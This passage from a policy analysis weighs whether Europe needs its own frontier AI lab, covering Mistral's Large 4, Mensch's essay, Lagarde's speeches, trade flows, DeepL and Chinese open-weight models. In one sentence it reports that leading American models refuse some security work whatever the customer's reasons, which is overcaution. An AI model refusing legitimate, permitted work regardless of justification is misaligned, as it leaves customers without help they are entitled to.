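But if the final run is cheap, a lack of money for it is not what keeps Mistral behind. Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, meaning better ways of designing and training models. Anthropic does not publish its best methods, so Mistral would have to discover them or hire people who know them. If Mistral trained a model with 10^26 operations next year using its present methods, the model would be better than Large 4 but probably worse than one Anthropic trained with the same number of operations. Anthropic can also afford much larger runs whenever it thinks they are worth the money.

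Finding better algorithms also takes compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers have to test their ideas by training models. A lab with fifty times the revenue can run many more of these tests. Some cheap models are also good because they were trained with the help of expensive ones. Kilo points out that Google distils its smaller Gemini models from larger ones, and argues that a lab can't produce a competitive general model without a large "teacher" model of its own or access to somebody else's. That is too strong, because Mistral did produce Large 4, but a lab that already owns a better, larger model can certainly make a good small one more easily.

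Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the most common argument against a European lab but strengthens a less common one. Governments can lend money or speed up a grid connection, but they can't quickly provide several years of accumulated research.

### Leading, staying close behind, or being ready to build

People who argue about whether Europe "can" build frontier AI often have different aims. The most ambitious is to build models at least as good as the best American ones. Letters from Prometheus argues that Mistral is Europe's only candidate for this, because the gaps between the top labs are fairly stable and a new company would not break into the group. It proposes a 5-gigawatt data centre by 2030 and rules that require European governments to choose a European provider.

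By Mensch's rule, 5 gigawatts costs $250 billion over five years, ten times what Mistral is worth. The argument about stable gaps also counts against Mistral, which is outside the leading group. Mistral can't lead with the money it has or is likely to raise in the next two years. A breakthrough in its research could change that, since small labs sometimes find a better method first, but nobody can base an industrial policy on the chance of one.

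A more realistic aim is to stay some months behind the best models, with one that is good enough for most work and available on terms that Europeans control. Large 4 is roughly at this level in coding and further behind in science. A follower benefits from the progress in algorithms that Kaplan describes, because methods leak out through papers, open models and people who change jobs, and the cost of reaching last year's level keeps falling. Mistral's money would cover this for a few years. After that, the research budget has to come from customers, so enough of them must be willing to pay for a model that is not the best. Even with six times the compute, Mistral might only keep its place, because the labs ahead of it are adding compute too.

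Ward-Jackson and McBride propose a more modest goal they call "AI latency", an idea borrowed from nuclear strategy. Japan has no nuclear weapons, but it has the reactors, plutonium and engineers to make them fairly quickly if it decided to. Europe would likewise keep the ability to produce a "good enough" model if it lost access to the best, without building a frontier model itself.

This requires preparation, so Ward-Jackson and McBride want shared data and compute, trained people at every stage of the work, and a permanent programme to distil and adapt open-weight models. Governments would practise switching between suppliers and agree in advance on what counts as a crisis, somewhat like the mutual defence clause in the NATO treaty. Willing countries would start without waiting for the rest of the EU, and Mistral could be France's contribution.

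Ward-Jackson and McBride reject only using AI because it would leave Europe with no fallback. They also reject full independence, citing an estimate that a complete European set of chips, clouds and software would cost $300 billion and take ten years. That estimate covers replacing every layer, but Mistral is trying to replace only one or two. With Large 4, Mistral has shown that a European company can train a sub-frontier model from scratch for a tiny fraction of that sum.

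The main difficulty with latency is speed. The June suspension lasted 18 days, while the run that produced Large 4 took two months, not counting preparation or later reinforcement learning. In the first weeks of a crisis, Europeans would have to use models already on their machines. Kilo concludes that they should download and host the best open-weight models now. Kilo would gain from this because it sells software that works with many models, but following the advice costs little. The ability to train a new model would matter in a longer cut-off, when the downloaded ones became outdated.

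Mistral already has enough for latency. It has the staff and the chips, and it has just trained a model that would serve in an emergency. Keeping this ability is hard, because three hundred good researchers will not wait for a crisis, and their knowledge would soon be out of date if they did. They stay in practice by training models that somebody wants to buy, so a government that wants only latency would still need a lab like Mistral to find customers in ordinary years.

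## 15 October 2026: Mensch's essay and the argument from control

Mensch published "Build or surrender" on LinkedIn nine days after Mistral previewed Large 4. He warned that leaving frontier models to the United States and China would lock Europe into "a regime of economic dependence unprecedented in the history of civilizations", as Constantin quotes him. That is an exaggeration, since colonial powers used to decide what whole countries could grow and whom they could sell it to. His more careful underlying argument is that anyone who builds on a model somebody else owns has to live with the owner's decisions, which he thinks a state can't accept for its most important systems.

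### The argument step by step

Cornelißen gives the fullest summary of the essay. A Chinese research group, TOP创新区研究院 (2026), in *造，还是投降？欧洲的AI路在何方？*, adds a few details. Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Europeans built applications for the internet and left the platforms to others. European companies now pay American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year.
2. The internet at least runs on open protocols, shared technical rules that nobody owns. A closed AI model has an owner.
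3. The owner can change the price, restrict what customers do with the model and withdraw versions they rely on. Everyone who has built on the model bears the consequences.
4. States are starting to use models in cyber defence and critical infrastructure.
5. A state has to be able to inspect such systems, change them, and count on still having them tomorrow.
6. Nobody can guarantee this for long with a model that somebody else controls, so Europe has to build frontier models itself.

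Mensch adds that other countries' open-weight models solve only part of the problem. Most of his argument is fairly convincing. The conclusion is the weakest part, because a state can control a model that is not among the world's best.

### The comparison with the internet

Europe relies on platforms built elsewhere partly because some Europeans tried to build their own, as France and Germany did with Quaero, and failed. Mensch's title offers a choice between building and surrendering, but Europe could build and still lose. The history is a fair warning about the harms of dependence, but it gives no reason to think that a second attempt would go better.

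The contrast between protocols and models is also less sharp than Mensch makes it. TCP/IP is a set of rules for splitting data into packets and delivering them, and browsers use another set, HTTP, to request web pages. Anyone can write software that follows these rules, but that did not prevent the dependence he complains about. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell services that run on these protocols, and they set prices and discontinue products much as an AI lab does.

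Connecting to a model is nearly as open. Many providers accept requests in the format OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often switch an application to a different model by changing a few lines. But while a web page looks the same whichever company hosts it, a new model answers some requests differently, so the company that switches has to test its product again.

Mensch is right about what owners can do. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuse some security work however good the customer's reasons are. Labs also retire old models regularly, so a hospital that has spent a year testing one has to start again. Owners have less power over prices, because the leading labs compete hard for customers.

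Mensch has described models as commodities. According to *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch*, a summary of a podcast interview, he said that about ten labs know how to build them and that none can keep a lasting edge. Yet in July he warned businesses that providers of closed models gain "immense leverage" over them. He said that these providers keep customers' data and may compete with them. The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers 'immense leverage'* found some basis for these claims, with caveats.

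Both views are hard to reconcile if the danger is a greedy supplier, since customers of a commodity can go elsewhere. They are easier to reconcile if the danger is a government, because most of those labs are in the United States or China. The June suspension, which Mensch cites in the essay, was an example of the second danger, since Anthropic owned the models and wanted to keep selling them.

### What a state needs from a model

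Europe does not yet depend on AI for much. In 2025 only 20% of EU companies with at least ten employees used it, according to Eurostat figures cited by TOP创新区研究院, and the share ranged from 42% in Denmark to 5.2% in Romania. But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in Vienna on 14 September that within a few years AI would screen goods at borders, pick tax returns for audit, dispatch trains, watch patients on wards and clear bank payments, as Stan (2026) reports in *Lagarde*.

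Few of these jobs need a frontier model. A tax authority can choose returns for audit with a small model trained on its own records, and it can keep that model permanently. Cyber defence does need one, because attackers will have better models every few months.

Mensch's requirements are also less demanding than they sound. Inspecting a model mostly means testing it, ideally with access to its weights and training records, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its hundreds of billions of parameters. An owner can agree to this kind of inspection by contract, as Anthropic has with METR. A state needs the weights and a permissive licence to change a model freely, and a copy on machines it controls to be sure of keeping access to it.

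A downloaded model meets all these requirements wherever it comes from, while a closed, French-owned model that customers could reach only through a server in Paris would not. The requirements therefore support models that users can keep a copy of. To justify a European frontier lab, Mensch needs his further premise that a state also needs the next version, and that those who only download models have no say in what is released next, or when. This is persuasive for cyber defence but much less so for tax audits.

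Having a frontier lab in the country doesn't guarantee that the government can use its models however it wants. When Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for certain purposes, the government could punish the company but still did not get the models on its own terms. France could have the same quarrel with Mistral. The French government would have more leverage over Mistral than it has over an American company, but Mistral would still be a private firm with its own views on what to sell.

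### Contracts, several suppliers and easy switching

Cornelißen thinks the argument over a European frontier model misses most of what sovereignty means in practice. On this view, sovereignty is the ability to decide, and the test is what it would cost to leave an arrangement. Governments and companies have the most influence when they buy. An authority that names a product in its tender, or signs a contract it cannot leave, has given up its freedom to choose.

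A good contract can fix the price, keep a version available for some years and forbid the provider from training on the customer's data. Those terms address much of what Mensch fears from owners, but a contract can't stop a government from ordering the owner to cut off foreigners, as happened in June. In theory, a lab could deposit its weights with a European trustee, as software makers sometimes do with source code. But few labs would agree to hand over their most valuable asset, and the US government could treat the deposit as an export, on far stronger legal grounds than it had in June.

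Anton Leicht proposes going beyond a contract and connecting European industry closely with the American labs, because Europe has industrial data and expertise but lacks frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, calls this a recipe for "further capture". That criticism is fair unless Europe can withdraw what it contributes as fast as the United States can withdraw the models. The United States can cut off access to a model within minutes, but a European manufacturer can't take back data that a lab has already trained on.

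Using several American suppliers protects a European company if one lab cuts it off, but not if the US government restricts them all. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that each American lab has a 5% chance in any year of cutting off its European customers for reasons of its own. A company that can use any of three labs then has a one in 8,000 chance (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) of losing all of them in the same year. If there is also a 2% chance that the US government restricts every American lab at once, the risk of losing all three rises to about one in 50, and adding a fourth American supplier makes almost no difference.

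Lagarde made a similar point in Venice shortly after the June order. Il Sole 24 Ore reported her as saying that Europe depends heavily on a handful of companies concentrated in a single country. A company therefore needs either at least one supplier from another country or a model it can run itself.

Cornelißen suggests that a team prepare to switch models by putting a layer of code between its product and the model, so that it can replace the model without rewriting the product. The team would also write prompts and tests that work with more than one provider, and choose a replacement in advance that it could run itself if necessary. This is good advice and takes little work. At the moment, the replacement may well be Chinese, and CFG, a think tank, warns that using Chinese models uncritically exchanges one dependency for another.

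Switching is also slower where mistakes are dangerous. A law firm can change models over a weekend, but a hospital that uses a model to monitor patients has to check that the new one detects the same emergencies, and a regulator may have to approve it. The hospital needs a backup it has already tested, and has to retest it with each new version.

### Is a model from Paris foreign in Cologne?

Cornelißen argues that to a company in Cologne, a model from Paris is just as foreign as one from San Francisco, only under a different legal framework. Mistral's own launch of Large 4 is an example. On 6 October the company promised to release the weights by the end of the month, but did not name a licence in its announcement. When Cornelißen wrote on 26 October, customers had neither the weights nor the licence terms. Mistral kept its promise three days later, but it had set the date and chosen the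 licence itself, as Mensch complains that other owners do.

Cornelißen concedes that the legal framework is a real advantage, for example in determining which authorities can demand access. The framework matters more than this brief concession implies, because EU law forbids member states to restrict sales to one another except on narrow grounds such as public security, and a company in Cologne can go to court if a government breaks that rule.

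EU governments sometimes break single-market rules in an emergency. In March 2020 Germany banned exports of masks and other protective equipment, even to its EU neighbours, and lifted the ban after about two weeks under pressure from the European Commission. The June suspension lasted about as long. But Germany's neighbours had rules they could invoke and the Commission to enforce them, while Britain could only ask the White House for a favour in June, and the White House refused.

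A French model is therefore less foreign in Cologne than an American one, and safer for a hospital or ministry if the two are about equally good. But Mistral could still raise its prices, go bankrupt or stop supporting a version, so its customers need to be able to switch to something else, just as customers of American companies do.

### Does reliance on American chips undercut the case?

Mistral trains its models on Nvidia chips, which the US government could stop it from buying. Mensch is open about this dependence, and told the French lawmakers in May that dominance in AI would depend on control of chips, energy and compute, according to *Mistral AI's CEO says Europe has 2 years* (2026). He also hopes that a large European market for data centres would persuade chipmakers such as TSMC or Samsung to build factories nearby. geopolitique.eu's *Towards An Open, Resilient, Non Aligned AI*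 (2026) argues that only the United States and China can aspire to control every layer of the technology.

A chip embargo takes effect much more slowly than the withdrawal of a closed model. A chip already in a French or Swedish data centre keeps working after deliveries stop, until it breaks or costs too much to run. If chips last five years and a company has bought the same number every year, an embargo leaves it with 80% of its chips after one year and 60% after two. The company could keep running its existing models and have time to negotiate.

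But an embargo would immediately end Mistral's plans for more compute, so it could not stay near the frontier for long. Reliance on American chips therefore only slightly weakens the case for keeping models under European control, but it weakens the case for trying to build the best ones much more.

Europe has some bargaining power because chipmakers need ASML's machines. In a speech in Munich in February, Lagarde (2026) distinguished three strategies: independence (producing at home), indispensability (being strong in something others need) and diversification (using a spread of suppliers). She warned that these strategies can conflict, and chips are an example. If Europe threatened to withhold ASML's machines to keep its access to American models, the United States could respond by cutting off Mistral's supply of chips.

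### Lagarde on dependence as leverage

Lagarde's Vienna speech, *A new age of capital* (ECB, 2026), is the best independent support for Mensch, since she does not run a company that sells AI. She said the United States had produced 59 notable AI models the year before, China 35, and France and Britain one each. The United States also hosts three quarters of the world's AI compute and Europe 5%.

She worried mainly about negotiations. Withdrawing access would affect every sector at once, which she said would be "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe". Another government could use it in talks about tariffs or digital taxes, for example. According to the Guardian, as relayed by 观察者网, the Trump administration had already shaken trust with its tariffs, its demand to take over Greenland and its threats to withdraw troops from Europe.

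Russia arguably once held leverage of this kind. It supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021, and Europeans used gas to heat homes and run factories and power stations. By 2023, after Russia had cut deliveries, they had reduced that share to about 15%, mostly by buying elsewhere and using less. This was very expensive, but they could buy gas from Norway, the United States and Qatar. If Europe lost access to American AI, it would have far fewer alternatives.

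A simple calculation shows how the leverage works. Suppose the EU wants to keep a digital tax that brings in €10 billion a year, and that losing American AI for a year would cost its economy €100 billion. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington will carry out a threat to cut it off, the expected loss is €20 billion, and giving up the tax is the cheaper choice. Now suppose that Europe has a backup model that can do 85% of the work. The damage falls to €15 billion and the expected loss to €3 billion, so the EU keeps its tax. (The figures are again invented.)

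In this example, any backup that prevents more than half of the damage is enough, and a better one adds nothing to Europe's bargaining position. Lagarde similarly asked for models that are "good enough" for most tasks and run in European data centres, after which the threat of a cut-off would lose its force. *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an essay from the investment firm Air Street's publication Air Street Press, also argues that Europe should aim for leverage rather than parity.

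A backup is useful only if Europe has enough machines to run it for everyone who suddenly needs it. Lagarde said that Europe already has too few data centres to meet its own demand, that the gap would grow more than sixfold within a decade, and that closing it could cost up to €600 billion. Large 4 may well be good enough for most office work, but Europe has too little compute for it to quickly replace the American services Europeans use.

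Lagarde also said that if Europe does nothing, it will either adopt AI slowly because it can't protect its data, and so give up growth, or adopt it fast and risk losing the freedom to run its economy by its own values. She agrees with Mensch that dependence is dangerous, but asks for less than he does.

### The precedent of Galileo

Europe has built an expensive alternative to a good American service before. In the 1990s Europeans decided to build their own satellite navigation system, Galileo, although the American system, GPS, was free and covered the whole world. According to TOP创新区研究院, opponents asked why anyone should duplicate a free service, or guard against an ally. Supporters replied that the US Defense Department could switch GPS off. Until 2000 the department also deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate.

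Galileo suffered delays and cost overruns. Its planners had aimed for 2008, but the first services began only in December 2016, and in 2019 the whole system failed for several days. Even so, Galileo works, and phones commonly use it together with GPS, so users hardly notice when one of the two has problems. TOP创新区研究院 argues that it has also changed Europe's position in negotiations over satellite navigation, because Europe can now refuse an offer it doesn't like.

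Galileo is a precedent for having a backup, though the United States stopped degrading GPS when Galileo was still only a plan. Private companies were supposed to finance part of Galileo, but the arrangement collapsed in 2007 and the EU paid instead. Few customers will pay much for an alternative to something free. Mistral is in a better position because its American rivals charge for their models, but customers still won't pay it extra for the protection it gives the rest of Europe.

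Galileo was still worth having despite arriving eight years late, though, because a satellite lasts for more than ten years and a position accurate to a few metres is as useful now as it was in 2016. A model is out of date within months, so one that arrived eight years late would be worthless, and Europe would have to keep paying for new ones.

Galileo also belongs to the EU, unlike Mistral, which belongs to its founders and investors. The EU decides who may use Galileo's encrypted government signal, and after Brexit it shut Britain out of the security work on that signal, although British companies had helped to build the system. Europeans who control a technology can evidently restrict access too, so European control would reassure a German company more than a British one.

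### The argument from talent

Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, gave a different reason for having a frontier lab in a comment under Mensch's essay. As TOP创新区研究院 summarises it, Sitzmann argued that frontier labs are where young researchers learn how the technology works, and that people who leave them found other companies. Europe gets this benefit only if it has frontier labs of its own. Sitzmann added that robots need the same infrastructure and insights as language models, so a Europe that gave up on language models would lose its independence in robotics too.

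There is good historical evidence that people who worked at one company can go on to found many others. The founders of Intel and AMD, two of the largest chipmakers, had worked at Fairchild Semiconductor. Mistral is an awkward example because American companies trained its three founders in Paris, one at Google DeepMind and two at Meta's research lab.

TOP创新区研究院 replies that head office decides what a branch researches, how much compute it gets and whether it survives. It adds that the most valuable skills stay there too, such as running tens of thousands of chips together, cleaning data on a huge scale or rescuing a failed training run. It is right about control, since Meta could close its Paris lab tomorrow. But its claim about skills is doubtful, because Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix helped to create LLaMA, Meta's first widely used language model, while working in Paris, and then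 used what they had learned to start Mistral.

So Europe needs labs where people train large models, and it is safer if some are European-owned. As with Lemke's point about technical depth, it is harder to show that these labs have to be at the frontier. The main risk of staying behind is that the most ambitious researchers leave for a lab that is ahead.

On the day Mensch published his essay, The54, a group of European scientists and entrepreneurs, proposed another way to keep such people. Its open letter to EU leaders, *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), asks for flagship institutions for European talent, among other things. A public institute could teach many of the same skills if it had enough chips. But it would have no customers to complain when a model didn't work, and it would probably produce fewer founders than a company in which researchers own shares.

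### What Mensch stands to gain

If European governments followed Mensch's advice, Mistral would be the first to benefit. The Next Web pointed out that his July warning about closed providers led up to Mistral's own products. Mistral tells customers that open weights give them "the ability to see inside a model, adapt it", and keep what they build with it. Mensch's essay sets almost exactly the same requirements for states.

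Mensch's commercial interest is a reason to check his argument carefully, but not to reject it. Readers don't have to take his word that foreigners lost access to two models in June, and Lagarde, who has nothing to sell, reached much the same view of the danger. Cornelißen notes that the other side has interests as well.

Mensch's commercial interest may explain why he asks for frontier models when most of his argument supports only good models under European control. Mistral already sells good models, but investors pay far more for a company that might catch up with Anthropic than for one that provides a reliable backup, and the best researchers would also rather work for the first kind of company.

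## 20 to 26 October 2026: the argument about where the money goes

Five days after his essay appeared, Mensch went on the European Technology Network talk show and spoke mostly about money. He said Europe would get "leftovers" if it stopped building frontier models, and that apps built on American or Chinese models would give it a "big trade balance problem", Constantin reported. Kutylowski told Politico that Europe also had to capture the value in the technology itself, or leave much of the value creation to others. He gave the example of software engineering, where part of the budget that used to pay engineers now goes to AI models. If the models are American, that money goes to the United States.

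Mensch had made a similar argument about data centres in February 2025. According to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO* (2025), he wanted Europe to own and operate its AI infrastructure so that the money would not "just go back to the hyperscalers in the US" (the largest cloud companies).

Both men are clearly right that money leaves Europe. It is less clear that this makes Europe poorer, or that European models would keep most of the money there. Whether application companies get only leftovers depends largely on whether models become commoditised, but the trade argument can be checked separately.

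### Where the €260 billion comes from

Mensch's figure of more than €260 billion a year for American cloud services and software almost certainly comes from Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025). Asterès, a French economics consultancy, did the study for Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services.

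Asterès interviewed the heads of IT at six large French companies. On average, they spent about 2.2% of turnover on cloud services and software. Asterès assumed that small and medium-sized firms spend half that share, which gave €66 billion for France, and then scaled the result up by GDP. The rest of the calculation is short:

- EU companies spend about €400 billion a year on cloud services and software.
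- About 83% of it, or €330 billion, goes to American suppliers.
- Those suppliers produce about 80% of the value in the United States, which gives €264 billion.

By this estimate, European companies pay American suppliers €330 billion, of which €264 billion ends up in the American economy. Mensch gave the €264 billion as the total that European companies pay. One witness told the Assemblée nationale committee that European companies buy $285 billion of American services (the same €264 billion, in dollars) and that 80% of the value arises in the United States. That deducts the other 20% twice, because the €264 billion already excludes it.

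The estimate covers only companies, not households or governments, and it is very rough. Asterès calls the 80% its least certain input, and the estimates it found for the size of the European market ranged from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same percentages to that range gives between about €200 billion and €365 billion.

Official statistics can't settle the matter, because American companies book much of their European business in Ireland for tax reasons. On paper, the EU had a $225 billion surplus in computer services in 2022, of which Ireland accounted for $194 billion. France recorded imports of only €2.4 billion directly from the United States and €7.4 billion from Ireland, together less than a quarter of the €43 billion that Asterès estimated for France. Asterès thinks most of the difference reaches the United States as profits that subsidiaries send home, not as trade.

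Henri d'Agrain, who runs Cigref, told French lawmakers under oath in April 2026 that none of Eurostat, the European Central Bank or the International Monetary Fund had usable data. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 36* (2026), he considered this gap a more important finding than the €264 billion figure. EuroStack, which campaigns for Europe to build its own digital infrastructure, was less cautious and said the figure should become "a cornerstone" of the debate on competitiveness.

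*La vassalisation coûte à l’Europe 4 milliards par jour* (Bloj, 2026) presents a French investor's much larger estimate of €4 billion a day, or almost €1.5 trillion a year. That must include far more than cloud services and software, since it is nearly three times the highest estimate of the whole European market for them.

### Why payments are not the same as losses

The €264 billion is about 1.5% of the EU's GDP. Asterès compares it to the €360 billion that the EU spent on imported energy in 2024. Few people would call that energy spending a loss, because Europe got heat and electricity in return. European companies likewise got email, databases and accounting software, and most of them presumably thought these were worth the price.

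Making the same services in Europe would also take engineers, buildings and electricity, and most of the engineers already have jobs. Asterès estimated that if European suppliers took over 15% of the American sales by 2035, Europe would gain 463,000 jobs and €37 billion of output, or about 0.2% of GDP. Even these figures are probably too high, because the model includes the jobs that the new business would support but doesn't subtract the work those people would otherwise have done.

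Overpayment is a better measure of the loss. CIO Platform's *Rapidly rising cloud and software costs weigh on the European economy* (2026) summarises a second Asterès study, based on a survey of 54 heads of IT. Their costs had risen by an average of 8.7% a year for three years, and by up to 51% when a contract came up for renewal. In April, d'Agrain gave the committee early results that put the average excess cost to Europe at €68 billion a year. Of this, €45 billion goes to the United States, which is about a sixth of the figure Mensch quotes. The estimate comes from customers, who have an interest in lower prices, but it is at least an attempt to measure money for which Europeans get nothing.

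D'Agrain also said that the €264 billion could pass €500 billion by 2032. Growing at 8.7% a year, it would reach only about €470 billion, so prices would have to rise faster than they have so far to meet his projection.

These price increases are a weak argument for a European frontier lab. The price study leaves out AI, and the price of AI of a given quality has been falling. Asterès also assumed in its first study that suppliers raise prices because their customers find it hard to leave, whatever the supplier's nationality. A European company could do the same if its customers found it just as hard to leave. The money would stay in Europe, but the hospital or bank paying the bill would be no better off.

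### Would AI imports cause a trade problem?

A country can import far more of something than it exports without having a trade problem, as long as it earns enough from everything else. In 2024 the euro area had a surplus of €419 billion on its current account, which covers trade in goods and services as well as income from investments. That figure already subtracts payments for American software, as far as statisticians can trace them, so the digital bill at its present size is not causing a deficit.

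Mensch is worried about the future. If Europe imported all of the €1 trillion of AI a year that he forecast in May, and nothing else changed, the surplus would turn into a deficit of nearly €600 billion. The euro would probably fall, which would help exporters but make imports, including AI, more expensive. That would be a serious problem, but this scenario depends on a forecast with little evidence to support it, and assumes that companies could spend so much on AI without producing more to sell abroad.

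His warning is weakest for Chinese models, because a European company that downloads an open-weight model and runs it in Europe may pay the Chinese developer nothing.

### Following €800,000

To compare how much money each choice would keep in Europe, suppose a European software company has 100 engineers who each cost it €80,000 a year. It lets ten of them go and spends the €800,000 on AI instead. That is 10% of its €8 million wage bill, roughly the share that Mistral said it spends itself.

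The figures below are illustrative. They start from Mensch's rule of thumb that half of what customers pay covers the data centre and the other half is left for research and profit. The data centre's half is €400,000, of which €250,000 is assumed to pay for chips and other imported hardware, and €150,000 for electricity, buildings and local staff. Mistral is assumed to spend half of its research money on training compute, and five eighths of that compute money on imported hardware. The European host of the Chinese model adds a margin of €50,000.

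| Where the €800,000 goes | American closed model, run in Europe | Chinese open-weight model, European host | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported hardware for inference | €250,000 | €250,000 | €250,000 |
| Electricity, buildings, local staff and hosting margin | €150,000 | €200,000 | €150,000 |
| Research and profit | €400,000 | €0 | €400,000 |
| Left with the software company | €0 | €350,000 | €0 |
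| **Leaves Europe** | **€650,000** | **€250,000** | **€375,000** |
| **Stays in Europe** | **€150,000** | **€550,000** | **€425,000** |

For Mistral, compute for training and inference together comes to €600,000, or 75% of the bill. That is close to d'Agrain's estimate that infrastructure accounts for 80% of the full cost of AI and model development for 20%.

Kutylowski's point holds for the American model, since more than four fifths of the money goes abroad. All of it would go abroad if the lab ran the model in the United States. Mistral keeps €275,000 more in Europe, but almost half of its customer's money still leaves, mostly for chips. McKinsey's *Accelerating Europe’s AI adoption* notes that Europe's data centres and hardware come largely from non-European suppliers. A little of the chip money comes back, because chipmakers buy machines from ASML and optics from the German company Zeiss.

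The Chinese model keeps the most money in Europe because the software company does not pay for anyone's research. With the €350,000 it saves, it could keep four of the ten engineers. If trade were the only concern, Europe should run free foreign models on its own servers, but Mensch does not recommend this. The saving shrinks if the model does less work for the same compute or the developer starts charging for its licence.

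Where the money goes also depends on who owns the data centre. CSDS (2025), a research centre in Brussels, points out that cloud companies already make money from AI by building it into their services, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have 70% of the European cloud market. If the software company ran the Chinese model on one of their clouds, the hosting margin would also go to the United States. In this example, though, that margin is only €50,000, compared with €400,000 for research and profit. This supports Mensch's move from data centres to models, as long as customers will pay that much for a model.

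In France and Germany, nearly half of what an average employee costs goes to the state in taxes and social contributions. The state loses this money when the company replaces ten engineers with any of the three models, and gets it back if the engineers find similar jobs. Mistral's researchers pay French taxes, but they account for only a small part of the €800,000.

### When imported AI is worth the price

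The table shows where the money goes but not what the company gets for it. *Sovereignty is not European chatbot*, a comment from the Free University of Brussels (VUB) after the June suspension, argues that those who use the best AI first will get ahead in every field on which prosperity depends. On this view, using worse models than its competitors should worry Europe more than its AI bill.

Suppose the American model makes each of the remaining 90 engineers 20% more productive. Together they do the work of 108, so the company gets €640,000 of extra work from the same budget. If the ten who left find equally useful jobs elsewhere in Europe, the European economy is also €640,000 better off, even after paying the American lab in full. If they find no work, Europe loses the €800,000 of work they used to do and ends up €160,000 worse off, although the company still gains.

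Breaking even takes a productivity gain of about 11% if all ten replaced workers find equivalent work, and about 22% if none do. So where the model comes from matters less here than how useful it is and what happens to the people it replaces.

Choosing a European model for the sake of the trade balance makes sense only if it is nearly as good as an American one. If Mistral's model raised productivity by 15% instead of 20%, the company would lose €360,000 of work a year, while Europe would keep €275,000 more of its spending. The loss would equal the gain if the gap were just under four percentage points. This comparison favours Mistral, because much of the €275,000 would pay people who could have done other work. Mistral also charges less than the American labs for many tasks, but a large gap in quality would outweigh the saving.

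Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects that Europe gives up more than money for American models. Caffarra thinks *Europe 2031* would give up almost anything for access, including energy and permits for American cloud companies. The calculation should also include any cheap power that goes to a data centre when a European factory could have used it.

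Nobody has published good figures for what economists would need to know to settle the argument: how much more European firms produce for each euro they spend on AI, how much of that gain they would lose with a weaker model, what happens to the workers who lose their jobs, and how much profit the American labs make on their European sales. That profit is the closest thing to a real loss from importing AI, since a European lab could have earned it instead.

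### Does it pay to be the producer?

Kutylowski could make a better argument than the one about the flow of payments. Some industries make a country richer because their workers are unusually productive, and software may be one of them. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote in a 2024 report on competitiveness that European productivity fell from 95% of the American level in 1995 to 80% in 2022. Excluding the digital industries, productivity grew at about the same pace in Europe and the United States from 2000 to 2019. Asterès interprets this to mean that the United States gained more from having the companies that make the technology than from using their products, since Europeans could buy the same software.

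In the United States, a worker in the digital sector produces 70% more than the average worker, while in Europe there is hardly any difference. Asterès calculated that if Europe's digital companies did as well as American ones, the productivity of the whole European economy would rise by about 1.2%, which is worth more than €200 billion a year. This is several times what Asterès expects from winning back 15% of American sales.

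Asterès admits that the result is uncertain. According to the International Labour Organization, output per hour grew by 21% in the EU and 23% in the United States between 2005 and 2024, so the gap to explain may be much smaller. The calculation also doesn't show how to make the sector 70% more productive. American software companies produce so much per worker partly because they sell the same product worldwide. A company could do that with applications, as Legora is trying to, or with models. If Mistral sold mainly to European buyers who wanted protection from a cut-off, it would contribute little to this kind of gain.

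### What DeepL has at stake

DeepL has experienced the problem Kutylowski describes. When a company stops paying DeepL because its staff already have ChatGPT or Claude, its money goes to California instead of Cologne. This can happen even if general models translate no better than DeepL, as long as they are good enough for a customer who has already paid for them.

They are also cheap. In 2025 DeepL charged developers €20 per million characters. A million characters of English is about 250,000 tokens, which Large 4 can translate for less than a dollar at the prices Mistral set in October. DeepL's customers also get features such as consistent terminology and documents that keep their layout, but the company has to persuade them that these justify a price twenty times as high.

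DeepL is also far from controlling the whole value chain. In June 2025 it announced that it had installed a large cluster of Nvidia chips, the same kind that Mistral uses. Both companies send a good part of their AI spending to the United States.

Kutylowski told Tech.eu in September that being a private company had a "lot of advantages" at the moment (*DeepL boss*, 2026). But DeepL does not publish quarterly results, so outsiders can't tell how many customers it is losing to general models or whether specialised models are still a good business.

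DeepL could gain from European frontier models. If Mistral published a strong one under a suitable licence, DeepL could adapt it for translation without paying an American competitor. Public buyers who preferred European suppliers might also choose DeepL. But a better general model from Mistral would also translate better, and Mistral sells to the same kind of large companies as DeepL. If a customer left DeepL for Mistral instead of OpenAI, more of the money would stay in Europe, but DeepL would still lose the contract.

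## Autumn 2026: Chinese open-weight models as a third choice

A European company that doesn't want to pay an American lab or wait for Mistral to catch up can download an open-weight model and run it in Europe. In the €800,000 example, this option kept the most money in Europe. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, found in September 2026 that open models were gaining ground in cost, capability and adoption, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Most of the best open models come from China. On 6 October, the day Mistral previewed Large 4, Politico reported that the German search company Ecosia was replacing Mistral with several of them.

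### What the user of a downloaded model controls

When a company runs a downloaded model with its own software, or pays a host to run it, customers' data need never reach the developer. Ecosia writes on its help page that such a model cannot "phone home", which is true if the model only answers questions. If the company lets the model browse the web or run programs, the model can send data out, so the company has to restrict its connections as well.

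No foreign government can switch off a copy of an open-weight model that a European company holds, but a company hosting the model for customers can still withdraw it. In January 2026 the German web host mittwald retired two open-weight models and automatically redirected customers' requests to newer ones, as martin-helmich, a developer, recorded on the website of the publishing software Drupal. It replaced one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, with a Mistral model. Most customers would hardly mind such a change, but a hospital would suddenly be using a model it had never tested. The hospital could still move the old model to another host or run it on its own machines, which customers of a closed model can't do.

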